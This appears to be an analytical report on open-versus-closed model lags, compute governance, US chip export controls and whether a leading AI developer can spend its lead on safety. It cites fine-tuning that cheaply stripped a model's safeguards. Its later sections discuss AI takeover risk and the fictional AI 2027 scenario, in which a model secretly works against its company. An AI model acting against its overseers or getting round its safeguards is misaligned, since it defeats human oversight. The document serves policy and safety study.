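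Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, adds that open models are less robust in ways users notice. For example, they perform worse on long texts, and people using them as agents have to start over more often. He thinks Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than the leading American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to explain their success by this alone, and thinks their models are much closer to the leading ones than many people expected.

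This makes it hard to apply a single lag to every use. A company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably treat the best open model as two or three months behind. For a long, unfamiliar task, CAISI's estimate of six to eight months is probably a better guide, though even that estimate comes from tests whose answers a computer can score.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these measurements count from the date a leading developer releases a model, but the developer has usually had the model for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also calculate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5. That estimate is on the high side, because it assumes that Anthropic finished training as early as mid-February 2026.

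Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. Adding the full 114 days would make the lag 289 days, or more than nine months. That probably overcorrects, because Anthropic may have finished training later, and Amazon must also have had Ergo for a while before publishing it. A fair comparison would use the date when each company finished its model. Outsiders rarely know those dates, but leaders seem to wait longer than followers to release their models, so lags between public releases probably understate the real gap.

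A developer may also keep a model from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which CAISI tested. On PortBench it was barely better than GPT-5.5, but on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser it scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. So the best public models were close to the best existing models in some subjects and well behind in others.

Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays aren't new, since GPT-4's was longer than Mythos's. If the leaders' delays have stayed the same, every measured lag would be too short by a similar amount and the trend would be unchanged, but two examples aren't enough to show that the delays have stayed the same.

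### Why the gap opens and closes

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles: a leading developer jumps ahead by finding a new way to make models more useful, then others work out what it did, reproduce it and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

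| Era | First leading model | Open model that caught up with it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Roughly a year and a half |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | An updated R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The gap was also smaller at the start of the second era. The original R1 was 12 points behind o1, while Llama 2 had been 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on the scale for its era.

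Lambert describes one way followers catch up. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and followers, many of them Chinese, later buy the same tasks at a steep discount. By then the leaders are paying for tasks in new subjects such as law, accounting and health care, where useful public data is harder to find. He estimates that the subjects people test models on most change every 12 to 18 months.

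The other evidence fits the idea of cycles well. The gap Epoch AI measured closed in the summer of 2024 and reopened when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. In the forum analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests.

The evidence that followers take half as long in each era is much weaker. There are only three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the starting points and benchmarks afterwards. They start the third era with Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. GLM-5.2 was the first open model to pass GPT-5.2, after six months. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time followers took fell by less than a third from the second era to the third.

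An open model that catches up with the first model of an era is still behind the newest one. By the time the updated R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

Frontier performance also reaches consumer hardware within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI first reported in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. It compared models with up to about 40 billion weights on four measures, including GPQA Diamond and users' votes. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use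 may be somewhat longer.

By Epoch AI's later scores, an open model that fits on a top gaming card was roughly ten months behind the frontier in February 2026. Alibaba released the model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, that month, and it scored 144.9 on the ECI, a level the frontier passed with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It has 35 billion weights, uses 3 billion of them for each token, and takes up about 18 gigabytes at half a byte per weight.

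The finding still barely held in early 2026. Alibaba's hosted version earned that score, and a version compressed to fit on a home graphics card might do a little worse. Qwen 3.5 Flash's uncertainty interval runs from 141 to 151, which is wide enough to allow a lag of well over a year. Both small models and the frontier have improved since, so a result from February doesn't show whether the lag is still under a year in December.

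Around the same time, the best open model of any size was about six months behind the frontier by Epoch AI's stricter rule. A person with a gaming graphics card therefore had to wait perhaps four months longer for the same capabilities than someone who could rent a large machine.

### What is well supported in December 2026

Most of the evidence puts open models three to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Open models trail on nearly every measurement made this year. The exception is the set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then one of the two strongest closed models on sale. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind at release. The gap is larger on hard and unfamiliar tasks than on popular benchmarks, but even on private tests it is months rather than years. Estimates of two or three months therefore apply to open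 models soon after a release, in the subjects that suit them.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months to four between its two reports, but its method had changed, and the uncertainty interval for the first figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap averaged 8 points in the first five months of 2026 and had fallen to 5 by 1 September, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. But the gap on any one day depends heavily on who released a model last. Kimi K3.1 Pro then came within 64 days of the frontier, and a month later it was 93 days behind. The gap can therefore appear to grow or shrink depending on the starting date.

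These results only partly support the lag claim, because the leaders are only months ahead. No one outside the companies that build the leading models knows how far the best open model is behind the best model in existence.

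## Can compute still be used to govern AI?

Compute governance means regulating AI through control or knowledge of AI chips and large training runs. This is harder than it looked a few years ago, because followers are now only months behind the leaders and often reach the same capabilities with far less compute. But a serious follower still needs thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them.

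### Why chips looked easier to control than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for governing AI through compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects, with four features that help a regulator. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. A seller can refuse to supply a particular buyer. Inspectors can count chips and calculate how much arithmetic they can do. A few firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

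A regulator could use these features to find out who is training large models, influence who gets chips, or enforce rules. The suggestions included an international register of chips, compulsory reports from developers and cloud companies on large training runs, and a system in which several parties must approve a risky run before it starts. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which were desirable, and thought some needed basic research first.

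The case for governing AI through compute depends on the claim that only a few projects can reach the frontier. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips to train, only a few companies can build it, and inspectors could find them by their electricity use. But a training run on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, needs roughly 3 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. Sastry and colleagues listed progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of their approach, along with specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They also wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, so their approach would no longer cover a capability once it needs little enough compute.

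### Drawing a line at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. Gomes notes that developers can contest this presumption. The Act also lets the European Commission put a model below this threshold in the same category.

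Regulators use training compute because they can estimate it before a run begins, when there is no model to test. Epoch AI's estimates show that compute is now only loosely related to a model's ability. The ranges in the last column are Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? | ECI score |
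|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 126 (122–134) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Yes | Yes | 147 (144–154) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Yes | No | 150 (146–158) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | 148 (145–155) |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points more than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute, yet only GPT-4 exceeds the European compute threshold. The American threshold would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. At the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, the final training run for K2.5 would have cost about $10 million, which many companies could afford.

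A regulator therefore can't use training compute alone to tell which of two models is more capable, especially if different companies built them in different years. The table doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5, and at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the rate of progress, the compute needed for a given level of ability would have fallen by a factor of about 2.3 in that time. K2.5 used 11 times less compute than GPT-5. Better methods, distillation, tuning to public benchmarks and errors in the estimates could all account for the rest of the difference. Moonshot would also presumably have built a better model with GPT-5's compute.

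A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. At the same rate of progress, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 3 × 10²³ in two years, so a regulator who wants to keep covering that ability has to lower the threshold every year and will soon have to supervise many small developers. A regulator who cares only about the frontier has to raise the threshold as the leaders spend more, or it will cover a growing number of ordinary models. Sastry and colleagues recommended regular reviews of what the rules cover, but even with regular reviews, a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

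### What a training threshold leaves out

Training after the main run can improve a model a great deal while adding little to its total training compute. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek's V3 scores 133 and the updated R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base, scores 142, though R1's total training compute was only about a fifth higher. If a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, the compute that went into the stronger model doesn't count towards the new model's total.

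Harmful changes can be even cheaper. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of one of OpenAI's models by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, people who modify a model become responsible for it only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little compute to qualify.

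Users can also buy better results by spending more compute when the model runs. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem, and a test can tell whether an answer works. If the user lets it try 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The model's training compute is the same in both cases. A model that reasons for longer before answering gets a similar benefit, which a threshold for training runs doesn't measure either.

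### Do export controls hold China back?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. This is the largest test so far of control over chips, although the policy's main aim is to slow a rival country rather than to find dangerous training runs.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips. Epoch AI estimated that many of them have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. For whole countries, EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports an estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%. DeepSeek's founder had already complained that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July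 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing power. In November Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly for a year. Alibaba's announcement is the stronger evidence, because the company had little to gain from announcing slower growth, while a chip shortage could have been a convenient excuse for Tencent's late product.

Chips have also been smuggled past the controls. In one case, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Gomes. At $25,000 each, that would be 6,400 chips, three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes estimated that China's domestic AI computing power comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, legally obtained foreign chips and smuggled ones. The smuggled share is the least certain. Smuggling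 seems to have peaked between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, and controlled chips have since become more expensive in China. The apparent decline in smuggling could mean that enforcement improved or that smugglers got better at hiding.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without importing any. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026), a German news report, cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Yu's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (2026) had described allegations in July that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware for the model. Kimi K3 is therefore poor evidence that a company can get close to the frontier when export controls succeed in keeping it from using advanced chips.

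### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted this renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. It formally scrapped most of a January 2025 rule, including controls on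 the export of some model weights, so American policy now relies more heavily on controlling chips.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip,

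so a data centre reaches the limit at about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million hours of chip time on chips with the same top speed. With 750 of them, the run would take five months. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 would take about nine months, and one the size of GPT-5 more than eight years. The rule therefore still lets a Chinese company rent enough in one place to train a model that was impressive a year ago, provided the data centre has no other Chinese customers, but nothing near today's frontier.

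A week later The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on the likely effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-weight model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. If that is right, Z.ai responded to the shortage partly by designing a more efficient model.

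DeepSeek's own researchers estimated in October that losing all access to distillation could increase their lag behind the best American models from 3–6 months to 9, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The estimate doesn't measure the effect of chip controls alone, which is hard to separate from the effect of distillation in practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output to make up for scarce chips.

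### How much delay would stricter controls buy?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
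| Strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, and no sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without the strict policy, Rhodium Group expects a gap of about six times in 2027, so enforcement would double it. In the earlier example with three budgets, a given sum spent on training goes 7.8 times as far each year. Doubling the gap between a leader and a follower then adds

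12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 7.8 ≈ 4 months

to the follower's lag. With Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate of progress it adds eight months, and with MIRI's faster one about two. Strict enforcement could therefore roughly double the present lag, but it would not turn months into many years. The calculation assumes that followers train for themselves. They would lose less time if they could distil the leaders' models, and none at all in using a model whose weights someone had published.

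By 2030 China's own chip production will matter at least as much as American policy. Alibaba says it will train its next model on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek has used Huawei's for some of its work. Wei Sun, an analyst quoted by EconoTimes, thinks Chinese chips can handle some of the work of running models, but that training frontier models still requires the most advanced processors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that tighter export controls speed up China's move to its own chips. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the risk is real, because controls give Chinese chip makers customers who can't buy elsewhere.

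Some of what Chinese developers can do also depends on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate capabilities that come from China's own computing, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice tasks or spying. If American developers slowed down, the capabilities China gets from the United States would probably grow more slowly too. Governments therefore can't infer from a follower's current lag how fast it would catch up during a slowdown.

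### Copying is free, but running a million copies isn't

Anyone can copy published weights, but each running copy uses chips. Compute might therefore still be a way to govern how widely people use a model, even after it no longer limits who can get one. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if the worst risks came from the most capable models and from using them on a large scale, supervising the largest users of compute could address those risks "at least for a time".

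Take a model like Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, a copy that writes 30 tokens a second needs

2 × (32 billion) × 30 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹² operations a second.

If an H100 runs at a fifth of its top speed, it can run about 100 copies at once. A million copies would need nearly 10,000 chips, or 13 times the limit in the November rule. That many chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so their owner is probably a large company or a government. Moonshot's trouble with Kimi K3 shows that serving a popular model can use up a developer's chip capacity even after training.

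This kind of control would miss small-scale use. By the same arithmetic, sixteen rented chips could run about 1,600 copies, or fewer if memory ran short. A criminal group could do a lot of damage with that many, and someone planning a single biological attack needs only one. Limits on large-scale use are more relevant to dangers that grow with the number of copies, such as large numbers of automated hackers, or a company that replaces its researchers with AI and pulls far ahead of everyone else.

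Running a model also takes less compute over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, those million copies will fit on fewer than 750 H100s in a little over two years. The best models will still need large data centres, because their developers will use the savings to build more demanding models. So governing large-scale use has the same weakness as governing training, since it covers the newest capabilities better than any particular dangerous capability.

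### Checks inside the chips

One response is to change what regulators count. The November rule measures how much computing power a customer can use, so it covers post-training, distillation and everyday use as well as the main training run. The European guidelines of July 2025 added a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above it that can produce language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose AI, which brings lighter duties than those for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues also mentioned testing models' capabilities directly. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test and the results to decide which rules apply. That would catch a model like Kimi K2.5 if the compute threshold were low enough, but testing many more models costs money, and developers would have to hand over their models before publishing the weights.

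Other proposals would use the chips themselves for some of the checking. In attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses the key to sign a record of its work, and an inspector can verify the signature without seeing the developer's data or weights. Gomes wants chips to log training runs in this way and to limit how much computing anyone can do without such a record. He also discusses designs that would confirm a chip's location, which would make smuggling easier to detect, and others that would prevent someone from secretly running many copies of a model. Sastry and colleagues had suggested physical limits on how many chips people can connect, since a large training run needs thousands of them working together.

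Such checks would apply to running models as well as training them, and they could enforce an international agreement even if no government trusted the others to keep it. They would also give whoever controls the approvals a lot of power, and Sastry and colleagues listed centralised power among the risks of compute governance. A chip's owner has physical access to it and can try to tamper with it, so the design has to withstand attacks by governments.

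The checks also have to be in most of the world's advanced chips, which is feasible only while a few manufacturers supply nearly everyone. Export controls may make this harder by pushing Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. American rules for Nvidia's chips would then cover fewer of the projects that matter, and China would have to agree to put the same checks in its own chips.

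## What can a leading developer still do with its lead?

A developer that is months ahead of its rivals can spend some of that time on safety and still finish first. Many plans for advanced AI rely on this. These plans were easier to believe when people expected leads of a year or more.

### Plans that treat a lead as time

OpenAI made a well-known promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. The company wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it said that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical condition would be a better-than-even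 chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and help it would lengthen that project's lead by removing a rival. If the project is three months ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of the next company, OpenAI's withdrawal adds two months to its lead. If a dozen rivals were close behind, the withdrawal would add almost nothing. The promise therefore depends on both the entry claim, that only a few projects can reach the frontier, and the outcome claim, that what the leaders do first largely decides how things turn out. It also left OpenAI to judge whether a rival deserved its help.

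OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles left it out. Sam Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody had the ring, which is nearly the opposite of helping one project finish first.

In other plans, the leader itself slows down near the end. The idea goes back at least to July 2017, when *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* listed reasons a team might be forced to slow down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a recent version, which assumes a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead. The company keeps making its AIs more capable until they can take over both AI research and safety research. It then stops and spends most of its lead checking that it can trust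 them with the work.

If the company stops that late, its AIs can do much of the safety research, but they are also more dangerous. The company has to save part of its lead because the AIs will need time to build their successors carefully. The roadmap describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, and predicts that real companies will do something much less reasonable.

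In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States and its allies should have a "healthy lead" over China, say two years, so that they could "cash in" parts of it, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment or moving much of their computing power to safety research. He thought a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) likewise argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent precautions. In May the company estimated the American lead at several months or more, and thought that tighter chip controls and an end to unauthorised distillation might extend it to 12–24 months.

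*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by the political will they require and the time they would provide. The table adds the claims each plan depends on most.

| Plan | Time available for safety | Claims it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: countries agree to slow down together | 10 years | Entry, control |
| Plan B: the US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Lag, control, outcome |
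| Plan C: the leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Lag, control, outcome |
| Plan D: a small safety team works inside an unwilling company | Almost none | Outcome |

Plans B and C depend on the control claim because a lead ends when someone steals the model. Plan A depends on it because inspectors must be able to oversee every project that matters. Aschenbrenner's proposal is close to Plan B. The lags measured in 2026 are long enough for Plan C, but too short for Plan B unless they grow a great deal.

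### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. It has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
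- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose no team knows any capabilities, even its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so it gains εse/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

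s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance rises to 80%. The table gives the chance for other cases, all with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
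| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes a disaster less likely, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can be safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With the importance of capability (μ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

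Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's progress, including its own. If each team knows its own progress, learning about its rivals' progress can raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the teams are to one another.

In the model, when everyone's capability is public, a leader ahead by Δ can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being undercut, where e measures the hostility between developers. With Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, that limit is 0.3. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20% chance of success to letting the leader win. With e = 0.5, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.6. A leader can therefore become safer by reducing hostility as well as by extending its lead.

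In the model, the race has a single winner and only the winner can cause a disaster, which is a strong form of the outcome claim. If a trailing developer can cause one later, the leader's caution protects people less than these figures indicate. The model also doesn't include time, so it can't show how long a leader could pause.

### How long could a leader pause?

Epoch AI put the average lag for open models in early 2026 at four months. If a leader with a four-month lead stops, a follower that keeps improving at its usual rate will catch up in four months. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the follower needs eight months to catch up, but the leader makes four months' worth of progress in that time, so the total delay is still four months. That is less than the six months in Aschenbrenner's example, and a leader that wants to stay a month ahead can delay by only three.

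The gap to the closest rival limits what a leading developer can do with its lead, and that rival may well be another leading company rather than an open developer. In AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two American companies are one month behind the leader going into 2027. That leader could pause for a month before the other two caught up, unless they also paused.

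Unreleased models give the leader more time. If a follower is four months behind in public releases, but the leader holds its models back for four months (about the upper estimate for Claude Fable 5) and the follower holds its own back for one, the actual lag is seven months. This helps the leader against open developers that publish quickly, but much less against other closed developers, which also hold back finished models.

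Followers may also slow down when the leader stops releasing models, because many of them learn from its models' answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek's own researchers reportedly expected to fall further behind without it. But followers could still learn from the models already on sale. In the seven-month example, the leader's newest model on sale is four months behind its best unreleased one, which puts it three months ahead of the follower's best. The follower could learn from that model and make the first three months of progress at its usual speed. If it then worked at half speed without a better model to learn from, the remaining four months of progress would take eight months. The leader could therefore pause for eleven months before the follower caught up.

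That figure is optimistic because it requires every other leading company to withhold its new models too. Otherwise followers can learn from another company's model, as Z.ai did when Anthropic's safeguards hindered it. The AI2040 roadmap considers a more extreme case, in which American companies coordinate but have poor security, and China's progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods. The Americans would then lose almost none of their lead by slowing down early, since China would slow down too. Chinese developers' success with reinforcement learning suggests that they depend less on American models and methods than this case assumes.

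A pause of four to eleven months is long enough to test a model thoroughly, improve security or retrain a model that has a known fault. Nobody knows whether it is long enough to make a far more capable system trustworthy.

### When AI does the research

A month might be worth more if AIs did most of the safety research. People disagree about how much AI is speeding up research so far, but the effect on a lead is simple to calculate. Let L be the lead in months at the follower's ordinary speed. If safety research becomes g times faster and the follower's research becomes f times faster, a full pause allows

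L × g ÷ f

months' worth of ordinary safety research. The table uses a four-month lead.

| Situation | g | f | Ordinary months of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's research speeds up | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the leader has AI researchers | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Both have them | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Both have them, but people must check the safety research | 2 | 5 | 1.6 |

A short lead becomes more useful only if AI speeds up the leader's safety research more than it speeds up the follower. This is most likely if the leader keeps its best research AIs to itself, as a company called OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). By August 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times faster, compared with ten times for its Chinese rival, DeepCent. If OpenBrain's safety research also became 25 times faster, it could do two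 and a half months' worth of ordinary safety research in the time DeepCent took to close a lead that would ordinarily last a month.

Safety research may not speed up that much. The AI2040 roadmap predicts that people's ability to understand and check the AIs' work will become the main limit, as in the last row of the table. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that even if AIs do most or all of this research, how much time they have still matters.

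Faster research would also make it worse to be overtaken. Aschenbrenner thought that if AI progress became fast enough, a lead of only months could bring a decisive military advantage. A leading developer that believed this would be very reluctant to pause when the AI2040 roadmap recommends it.

### Stolen leads

A rival can also eliminate a lead by stealing the leader's model. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest, unreleased model. DeepCent still has far less computing power, so its research is half as fast as OpenBrain's, and by August it is two months behind. Later, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that a newer model is working against the company and asks managers to stop using it. The evidence is circumstantial, and the managers fear that a pause would let DeepCent take the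 lead.

This story illustrates why stolen weights don't necessarily make two developers equal, and how a theft can make the leader less willing to be careful afterwards, but it isn't evidence that such a theft would succeed. Theft is also a bigger problem during a pause, because the stolen model stays level with the leader's own instead of soon falling behind.

A developer that protects its weights can still lose its lead if its methods leak. Aschenbrenner expected American companies' secret methods to become worth as much as having ten or even a hundred times more computing power. He thought someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call, and that security in 2024 was so weak that China could easily get them. In 2019 Kokotajlo had imagined leaks, spying and sales cutting a project's lead from one year to six months.

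### Would rivals believe a pause?

A pause lasts longer if rivals pause too, but they may suspect that the leader is still training in secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a treaty without verification would not restrain either side, because each would fear the other's hidden work and carry on. Aschenbrenner also thought that such an agreement would not last, because a country could gain too much by breaking it.

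Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They argue that racing to build superintelligence is so dangerous that each country would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p should also hold back if

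10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means p > 1/9. On these numbers a little trust is enough. But if racing alone were worth 9 points, p would have to be more than one half. Inspections could provide the necessary trust, and Katzke and Futerman think they are feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI.

People at the leading companies doubt that one company can slow down alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*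 (2026) found the same view among executives and researchers that September. A company can also use its rivals as an excuse for not slowing down, but the signatories include people with the authority to slow their companies down, which makes it less likely that any of them plans to give up much of a lead alone.

### Would rivals allow a long lead?

A country could try to lengthen its lead by racing harder, but its rivals might then attack the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They expect a country that sees a rival trying to dominate through AI to begin with spying, then secretly damage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres. A country could build its data centres underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues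 estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still do damage.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the two-year lead he wants is the kind that would most alarm China. He expected China to accept a deal once it was clear the United States would win, although he acknowledged that both sides would be strongly tempted to strike first. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might not attack if it believed it could still win the race. In that case, though, the race would be close, and the leader would have little time to spend on safety.

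Hendrycks and colleagues may be too confident that the threat of sabotage would restrain every country. A country has to recognise a dangerous project in time to stop it, and if its rival's lead grows a little every month, there is no obvious moment to attack. Their scheme also relies on the claim that only a few projects can enter the field, because a country can threaten a few enormous data centres much more easily than hundreds of ordinary ones. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend inspections, data centres far from cities, and an understanding that nobody will fortify them.

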